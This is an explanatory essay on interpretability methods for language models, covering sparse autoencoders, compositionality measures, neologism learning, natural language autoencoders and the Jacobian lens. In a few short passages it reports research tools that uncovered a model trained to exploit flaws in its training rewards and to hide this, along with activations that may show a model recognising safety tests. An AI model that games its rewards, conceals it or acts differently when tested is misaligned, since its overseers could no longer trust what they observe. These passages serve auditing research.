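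One commenter objected that the animals in this example aren't really features, because they are just attributes that commonly occur together. The model couldn't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq accepted this, but replied that the animal directions still matter because parts of the model use them. Someone who knew only the attributes would find those parts very hard to understand. He guesses that cases like this are common, since there is little reason for different parts of a model to use the same set of features.

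The example also shows why the position of each direction matters, since a list of 1,000 animals would leave out the fact that the model arranges them by size and furriness. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* makes this point in general terms. The hope that each concept has its own direction has also weakened. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, accepts that networks don't build all their representations from straight lines, but argues that dictionary entries can still help researchers see more complex shapes.

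*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes how this could happen. If activations lie along a curve, an autoencoder can divide it into 500 short segments with an entry for each, while the model might use 100 directions that divide it differently. An autoencoder does something similar with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when it finds a set of entries for a word's position in the text. The essay argues more generally that autoencoders find features of the activations, while researchers want the features that the model uses in its computations. The activations also reflect patterns in the training text that the model may never use.

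One commenter replied that a translation doesn't need to match the model's own units. If a dictionary has "red square" and "red circle", researchers still learn that the model represents red, and they can add up the effects of the two entries to find the effect of red. This is reasonable with two shapes, but with the ten attributes above, they would have to add up a billion combinations for each value, most of which would not be in the dictionary. The essay's defender also pointed out that the same argument would justify describing a network neuron by neuron. That description is also accurate and contains the features, but they are hard to find in it.

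### How compositional is a representation?

These arguments compare dictionaries that somebody has already proposed. Elmoznino and colleagues' definition, *representational compositionality*, doesn't need a dictionary in advance. It is a ratio based on the shortest description of a set of activations Z in a private language:

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = [K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)].

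As before, the four terms in the numerator are the bits for the language p, its sentences W, the rule f that turns sentences into activations, and the corrections to the rule's mistakes. The denominator is the number of bits still needed once someone has the sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that the corrections measure how much of a representation is "ineffable", meaning the sentences can't express it. The lowest possible score is 1, when having the sentences saves no bits.

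Suppose the nine coloured shapes have nine unrelated activations, each of which takes 10,000 bits to write down, and the network has processed 10,000 pictures. The rule f is then a table of 90,000 bits, and the sentences take 31,700 bits. If there are no errors and the language takes hardly any space, C(Z) is 121,700/90,000 ≈ 1.35. Now suppose that half of each activation depends only on colour and the other half only on shape. The table then contains six half-activations, three for colour and three for shape, which take 30,000 bits in total, and C(Z) rises to 61,700/30,000 ≈ 2.06.

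Under this formula, small errors can also hide the difference. If every activation needs 100 bits of correction, only 1% of its length, this adds a million bits to the top and bottom of both fractions, and the scores become 1.029 and 1.031. Real activations are lists of continuous numbers that no short sentence is likely to reproduce exactly, so the result would depend heavily on how precisely researchers recorded them. Elmoznino and colleagues note that smooth representations score low for this reason, and suggest that a version with continuous parts may be possible.

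Nobody can calculate C(Z) exactly in general, because the K terms are Kolmogorov complexities. An exact answer would also require searching every possible language, set of sentences and rule. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it only for artificial data whose rules they had written themselves. They suggest estimating it by training a network to find the private sentences, but they didn't try this.

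Estimation is easier when the sentences already exist. Researchers then need only K(Z) and K(Z | W), and they can estimate K(Z | W) by training a network to predict representations from sentences. The network predicts each representation before seeing it and then learns from it, and the researchers add up the bits needed to correct every prediction. The total is smaller when the network learns the rule relating sentences to representations more quickly.

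Elmoznino and colleagues used this to test codes that networks developed to describe objects to each other. Without regular resets of the networks, a code scored 1, meaning that its messages had an entirely arbitrary relation to the objects. With resets, the score was higher, which fits the other experiments with new learners. They also found that English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese were about equally compositional. But they assumed that all five languages could express the same amount, and they took the "meanings" from a language model, so this is rather weak evidence about the languages themselves. None of these tests shows whether a language model composes its activations from parts.

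### Splitting the entries again

If a dictionary contains combinations, one could try to break them down. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the entries of a first, which had 49,152 entries for GPT-2's activations. The second autoencoder rewrote each entry as a sum of about four items from a list of only 2,304. People could also make sense of these smaller items.

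This supports the reply that researchers can recover parts from combinations. There are over a trillion ways to choose four items from 2,304, so the first dictionary has entries for only a tiny fraction of them. But the second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, so it may have found combinations too. And a vector can be a sum of several others even if the model never uses those others separately.

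In the same study, larger dictionaries contained some new features, but also entries with much the same information as those in smaller ones. If larger dictionaries were simply more complete, one would expect them mainly to add new features. The title's conclusion, that autoencoders don't find a single correct set of units, seems right. But a model might still have such a set that this method can't find.

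*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains another, mathematical reason for doubt. When a dictionary has more entries than an activation has numbers, many different sets of strengths can add up to the same activation. For instance, if the dictionary has entries for red, triangle and red triangle, one can describe a red triangle with the first two or with the third. Selecting one description requires a further criterion. Under sparsity, it is the third, because it uses one entry instead of two.

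*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) avoids this by choosing the concepts before training. It reports that the method works for new combinations of known concepts in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a program that produces images from text. This shows that a dictionary of concepts can be useful, but because researchers had to supply the concepts, the method is less helpful for finding out which ones a model already uses.

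### Do the entries predict what a model does?

An entry that people can easily label isn't necessarily something the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on networks with random weights. In an automated test of how interpretable the entries were, they scored close to entries from a fully trained network. Text has structure of its own, and even a random network preserves some of it.

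An earlier, informal experiment was more encouraging. Researchers randomised Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that most of its entries had no obvious meaning, while the best ones just responded to particular words. Entries from the trained model looked much better. The two findings are compatible if the automatic test gives high scores to entries that respond to single words, but then a high score is weak evidence that an entry represents anything more complex.

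Changing the activations is a better test, because it shows whether the model uses a direction. The Golden Gate entries pass this test. Researchers disagree about how well autoencoders compare with other methods. In the AxBench tests, autoencoders were worse at steering models than even simple alternatives, but a later paper argued that they can do better. Potts helped create AxBench, so he isn't a neutral judge. He criticizes the field's sudden enthusiasm for autoencoders in 2024, but he also thinks it was irrational to drop them so abruptly the next year.

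Steering with one entry doesn't show what happens when several change together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes a direct test of this. Researchers choose some of the active entries for a prompt and then remove them in different combinations, leaving the rest of the activation as it was. If the entries contribute independently, the effect of removing two of them should equal the sum of their separate effects:

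effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B).

The decoder only adds entries together, but their effects may not add up. Later layers can respond to one entry only when another is present, much as a person reacts differently to "fire" and "fire drill". If the effects don't add up, the entries might still be correct, but researchers couldn't predict the effect of a combination by studying its entries one at a time.

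*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) looks for a similar problem in the autoencoder itself. In one preliminary experiment, the researchers built artificial activations from 10, 50 or 100 known features in a 50-dimensional space. Each feature was active a fifth of the time, independently of the others. Because the researchers knew which features were present, they could check whether the entries for a combination followed from the entries for its parts. This check is harder in real models because nobody knows their true features.

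### Choosing the size of the dictionary by counting bits

Researchers could choose the dictionary that gives the shortest two-part code, including the bits needed to correct errors, instead of penalising active entries. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) proposed this long before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. It uses the total code length to decide how many entries a dictionary should have and how many should be active.

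In the colour-and-shape example, the total is lower with the six parts if all nine coloured shapes are equally common. But if every triangle is red, every circle is blue and every square is green, three combinations are enough, and the dictionary of parts is twice as long. Unlike the sparsity penalty, this method results in combinations only when storing them lowers the total for the data.

In a more recent test on photographs, *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) changed the penalty so that the dictionary used fewer entries overall. The new method reproduced the images more accurately than the usual one with fewer entries, which also shortened the total description.

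Language models are a harder case because the shortest description of their activations may not be the one they use. A model might keep colour and shape separate even if every triangle in its training text were red. The shortest description would then have a single entry for red triangles, and only a test of how later layers use the activations could show that this entry was a mistake.

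## Describing a model's concepts in sentences or in new words

People can easily understand a direction that stands for red triangles, because they already know what red triangles are. A model may also have concepts that no person has. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with a move against the champion Lee Sedol, and it won the game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that if AlphaGo had picked up some general pattern on the board, people still don't know what it was.

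An optimist might say that people could learn such a concept in the same way that they learn what a bad mopper is:

1. The model's concept is built from parts.
2. People already have concepts of those parts.
3. An explanation of bearable length can state how the parts go together.
4. People can carry out the instruction.

Therefore people can acquire the concept from words they already know.

Even if all four premises are true, somebody still has to find the right explanation and check that it is right.

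Lewis Smith's objections to listing a model's features also count against premise 1. If a chess program's reasons for a move exist only in its search as a whole, the program may have no separate concept to take apart.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim deny premise 2. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect that even concepts that seem to be shared would differ on close inspection. This is plausible, but it doesn't refute the premise, which is only about the parts that make up concepts. A model's concept of sentiment could differ from ours and still be easy to describe, for example as our concept with two exceptions. The premise fails only if the parts differ too. They might, since changing a single meaningless word in a prompt can completely change a model's answer, so models seem to respond to distinctions that people don't make.

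They also attack premise 3. They accept that any concept may have a description in ordinary language, but expect many of these descriptions to be too long to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to name a concept that people already understand, as the break-even rule for new words implies. But someone still has to explain the concept first, and the new word doesn't shorten that explanation.

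Words for intermediate concepts can shorten an explanation if they are reused. Suppose a concept takes ten terms to define, each of those takes ten more, and each of those takes another ten. Spelled out in full, the definition has 1,000 words. If the ten first-level terms are all defined with the same ten second-level terms, a teacher can define these 20 terms in ten words each and then the concept itself in ten, for a total of 210 words. If none of the terms recur, there are 110 to define and the total is 1,110 words, so naming them makes the explanation longer. Chess players can explain a lot in a few words because terms like "fork" and "pin" come up all the time.

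Premise 4 is false for Sabien's sazens, which are accurate summaries that mislead anyone who doesn't already have the concept. It is also false for rules too big to hold in mind. A book could list a thousand conditions for a good move, but no player could check them all during a game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow a requirement called *proximity* from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, under which a new word is useful only for a concept the learner could reach with help.

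### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think of interpretability as a communication problem. People need to refer to a machine's concepts and convey their own concepts to it, and both require words at a useful level of detail. A network's calculations are a complete and exact account of what it does, but nobody can understand a large network by reading them. The sentence "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand, but too vague to predict many moves. Words that last tend to fall between these extremes, because people rarely need very specific words and learn little from very general ones.

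They also argue that new words protect researchers from seeing what they expect to see. Researchers at OpenAI found a single activation that tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded people that the activation probably differed from human sentiment in ways nobody had yet discovered.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that programs that are better than people at something are likely to have more concepts that people lack, in reply to the objection that models will come to share our concepts as they improve. Their argument seems right for Go and chess, though it leaves open how many of these concepts people could learn with a good explanation. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept isn't the same as understanding it.

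Their first experiments mostly taught human concepts to Gemma, a small Google language model. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. A new word trained to mean "varied" made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

Another experiment went in the other direction, from the model to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. With the new word in place of "good", the average score was 3.8 when they asked for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones, although the training had never included "not". In one case, the second request made Gemma refuse to give a recipe for tiramisu. This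 fits with Gemma often giving refusals low scores, a pattern the researchers could also have discovered by reading the low-scoring answers.

### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this method in more detail on a newer version of Gemma. An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word when it reads text. *Neologism learning* adds a word to the model's vocabulary and trains only the new word's embedding:

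1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it can change.
2. Add a new word, and start its embedding as a copy of the embedding of some neutral word, such as "accurate".
3. Collect questions, and add to each a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
4. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and one that is typical of the model.
5. Adjust the embedding until the answers that show the concept become likely.

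In the simplest version, training chooses the embedding E that minimises the average of

−log p(y | x, E),

where x is the question with the request and y is the answer that shows the concept. The researchers got better results when training also rewarded the model for making this answer more likely relative to its typical one. They used 2,100 examples for each of seven simple concepts, such as flattery or short answers. Gemma behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

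The researchers then ask the model for synonyms of the word or a description of its meaning, which they call *self-verbalization*. The model has seen only answers, never a definition. To check its response, they replace the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and see whether the answers change in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

They came up with this test after an odd result. They had trained a word on single-sentence answers, and one of the synonyms Gemma gave for it was "lack". They thought this was wrong but asked Gemma for "a lack answer" anyway, and its answers dropped from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to four.

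Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma ended it with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an informal post about the research, reports that "lack" and the new word both produce this terse tone, while asking for a "single-sentence" answer doesn't. The post gives no figures for this comparison, and counting sentences can't capture the tone, since those four words count as four sentences. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" *machine-only synonyms*. These synonyms show a weakness of plug-in evaluation as a test of explanations. "Lack" passes because it works on a model, but it would mislead a person who wanted to know what the new word meant.

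For each concept, the researchers measured how far the new word or its replacement moved Gemma from its usual behaviour towards the training answers:

gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score).

For single-sentence answers, the usual score was 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2, so "lack" closed 27.1/41.7 ≈ 65% of the gap. The main results were:

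| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Descriptions did almost as well as the new words on average, and much better than single existing words. This is encouraging for explaining concepts in sentences, but the experiment doesn't show that sentences can convey a concept that people lack. All seven concepts had short descriptions from the start, because the researchers created the training answers by giving a stronger model ordinary English instructions.

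The figure of 127% for wrong answers shows that a description can be effective without being accurate. The description was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. Such answers are wrong, but the new word didn't mean answering in that way. The descriptions also weren't entirely Gemma's own, because Gemini produced them by summarising Gemma's replies to twelve questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have based its summary on how often Gemma used the word rather than on Gemma's statements about it.

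Some of the synonyms may come from the embeddings' starting values. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Even so, asking for a "precise" answer closed 48% of the gap for short answers, so these synonyms can still affect Gemma's answers.

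The researchers also trained three new words together to test whether Gemma could combine them. The words stood for short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers that Gemini would find more probable than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded at the last, which has no everyday name, 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. With all three words together, the combined score was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for examples. Examples did slightly better for the combination of short and numerical, which people can easily describe. This is some evidence that new words are most useful for concepts that existing words don't describe. However, it shows only that people can ask for more probable answers, not that they understand what makes an answer probable.

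Gemma can also only read the new words, not write them. People still need sentences made of old words to find out what the new ones mean, but neologism learning gives them something to ask about and a way to test the answers.

### From activations to text

Neologism learning requires examples of a concept, so researchers must already have a concept in mind. Other methods start with an activation and produce text about it.

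One approach is to train a language model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, researchers might take activations from a conversation in which the assistant is told to bring up quantum mechanics. Because they know the instructions, they know the right answers to questions about how the assistant will behave, and they train the oracle to give those answers. They then test it on other questions whose answers they know.

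*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles did better if they were first trained to turn activations into text, even if they only had to reproduce the preceding words. But rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Researchers can only train oracles on questions they can already answer, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to discover unfamiliar concepts.

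Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed *natural language autoencoders* to avoid this limitation. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but it uses English text instead of a list of dictionary entries. One copy of the model, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only z and produces an activation ĥ. The system is trained to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the verbalizer's reward increases as ĥ gets closer to h.

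Minsky's Mary does something similar when she rebuilds her idea from her own words and compares it with the original, so the system shares one of her problems. The reconstructor and the verbalizer start as copies of the same model, so a description that works for the reconstructor might depend on concepts that people lack, or even on a private code. To test for a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it seems to depend mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

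The researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing h̄ scores 0. The systems they trained for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. Training on reconstruction alone can produce garbled text, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which brought the score to 0.3 or 0.4.

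They also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was already planning its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In about half the attempts, the next line ended with "mouse" or "house".

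These descriptions can help researchers find problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions generated from its activations referred to a user whose native language was Russian. This led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that had learned to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it, and to hide this. With the descriptions, the agents could find the underlying cause even without access to the model's training data.

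*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the autoencoders' mapping from activations to language has compositional structure, based on tests with word analogies. This gives some support to premise 1 of the optimistic argument, at least for ideas that existing words can express.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a method that doesn't require training a model to write descriptions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which finds the words that an activation makes a model more likely to use, now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation there would affect the activations in the final layer, and average the results:

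J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale the result, and apply the table W_U that the model normally uses to turn its final activations into scores for words:

word scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ).

The highest-scoring words form a short list. When told to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 just counted, but words like "thoughts" and "consciousness" ranked highly in its activations. So did "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

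Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used these representations by changing or suppressing them. Without them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. The researchers conclude that models have a small set of representations that they can both report and reason with, while most of their processing happens outside this set.

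This method is less likely than a written description to add invented details, but it also conveys less. A list of words doesn't show how they go together. For example, a reader can't tell from "red, square, blue, circle" which shape is red. In its basic form, the lens also finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. So it can show that a model is representing a familiar concept in an unexpected place, but it can't give people a concept that has no word.

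### Descriptions that work without being true

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstructing an activation from its description shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. Similarly, when a warden points out a colleague as "the man with the wooden leg", a visitor may pick the right man even if his leg is only in plaster.

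*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides strong evidence for this. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. They started one in the usual way, with Claude's summaries of text, and the other with false statements that they told Claude to write, such as that a South American textile craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. After the same further training, the two autoencoders were almost equally good at reconstruction, explaining 70% and 68% of the variance. But when Claude checked their claims against the text, it found that only 7.6% of the first one's claims and 0.7% of the second's were true.

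Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain much of this result. An autoencoder that began with only the part of Claude's summaries about the last word reached 67%. False statements could also vary with the text in regular ways that the reconstructor learned to use.

Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's summaries, the verbalizer repeated it at first but soon stopped. The sentence was the same each time, so it took up space without helping to identify anything. But training also made the normal system's descriptions less accurate than they were at the start, when 21% of its claims were true.

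These percentages are for a small model and a small set of training texts. For Opus 4.6, the same post cites Anthropic's figures of 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur over several words, and checking the conclusions by other methods. The advice is sensible, but all these figures measure the accuracy of claims about the text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking could be more accurate than these or less.

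Descriptions may also come from the verbalizer's training rather than from the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer details from a few clues. In the test with the model that exploited its rewards, the verbalizer began as a copy of that model, which had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward errors. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the study. That information may have been in the activation, but the verbalizer could also have supplied it from memory. The source matters less to an investigator who only wants to know what the model has learned than to one who wants to know what it was representing at that moment.

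In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether people can learn more from descriptions of a model's activations than from asking the model directly. They gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked it to identify the age of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. This suggests its activations contain information it can't easily report, although the verbalizer may again have done some of the reasoning.

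In another of their tests, the task was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers could check this by removing the hint and asking again. Better autoencoders did no better on this test, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. On some other tests, including one on the historical period of books, results got worse with longer training even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims for a short time at the end of training made descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

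The best way to check a description of a model's concept is with a test that doesn't depend on the description. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a model that correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers had found a feature for Texas that seemed to be an intermediate step. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, the replacement probably wouldn't have produced that answer.

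The couplet experiment comes close to this standard, since changing the description changed the rhyme. Claims about beliefs are harder to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes mentioned a safety test when the model's own output didn't, and that they did so less often when the researchers made the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only reflected how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way. So the researchers have good evidence that the model's activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested.

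### Teaching by example

People can also learn a concept from examples, without a description. Lisa Schut and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They searched AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person, for concepts that human players didn't know but might be able to learn.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim report that four grandmasters learned these concepts, all of whom had won a world championship in standard, blitz or women's chess. Four players are too few to show how well the teaching method would work for others.

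This approach doesn't need premises 2 and 3 of the optimistic argument, since nobody has to put the concept into words. It does need learners who can grasp the concept, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think this is why it made sense to choose champions. Most people would need a lot of chess lessons before they could learn anything from AlphaZero's moves. Someone who learns a concept this way might also choose better moves without being able to explain the concept. A grandmaster who wanted to teach it would have to find words for it or show the next player the same kind of examples.
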